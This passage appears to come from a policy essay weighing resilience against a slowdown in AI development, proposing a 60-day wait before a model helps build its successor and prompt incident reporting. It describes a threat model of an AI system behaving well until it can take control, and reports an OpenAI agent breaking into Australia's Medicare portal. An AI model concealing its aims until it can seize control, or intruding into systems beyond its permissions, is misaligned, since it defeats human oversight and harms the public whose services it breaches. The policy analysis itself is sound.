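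Resilience works best against repeated harms, such as the AI-assisted cyberattacks of 2026, because people can learn from each one. It is a poor defence against a system that behaves well until it can take control, since people may have no chance to respond after the first failure. The case for a slowdown is therefore strongest for automated AI research, where a system's abilities could change faster than anyone can examine them. But waiting for a clear signal before slowing down means depending on measurements that are becoming less reliable, while a slowdown that starts without one will be hard to sustain if nothing bad happens.

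The two approaches conflict less over modest measures. A 60-day wait before a new model helps to build its successor would give defenders 60 days to find and fix the weaknesses it could exploit. Both approaches need prompt reports of incidents. Australia's government took 12 weeks to learn that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal, twice as long as Anthropic's delay.
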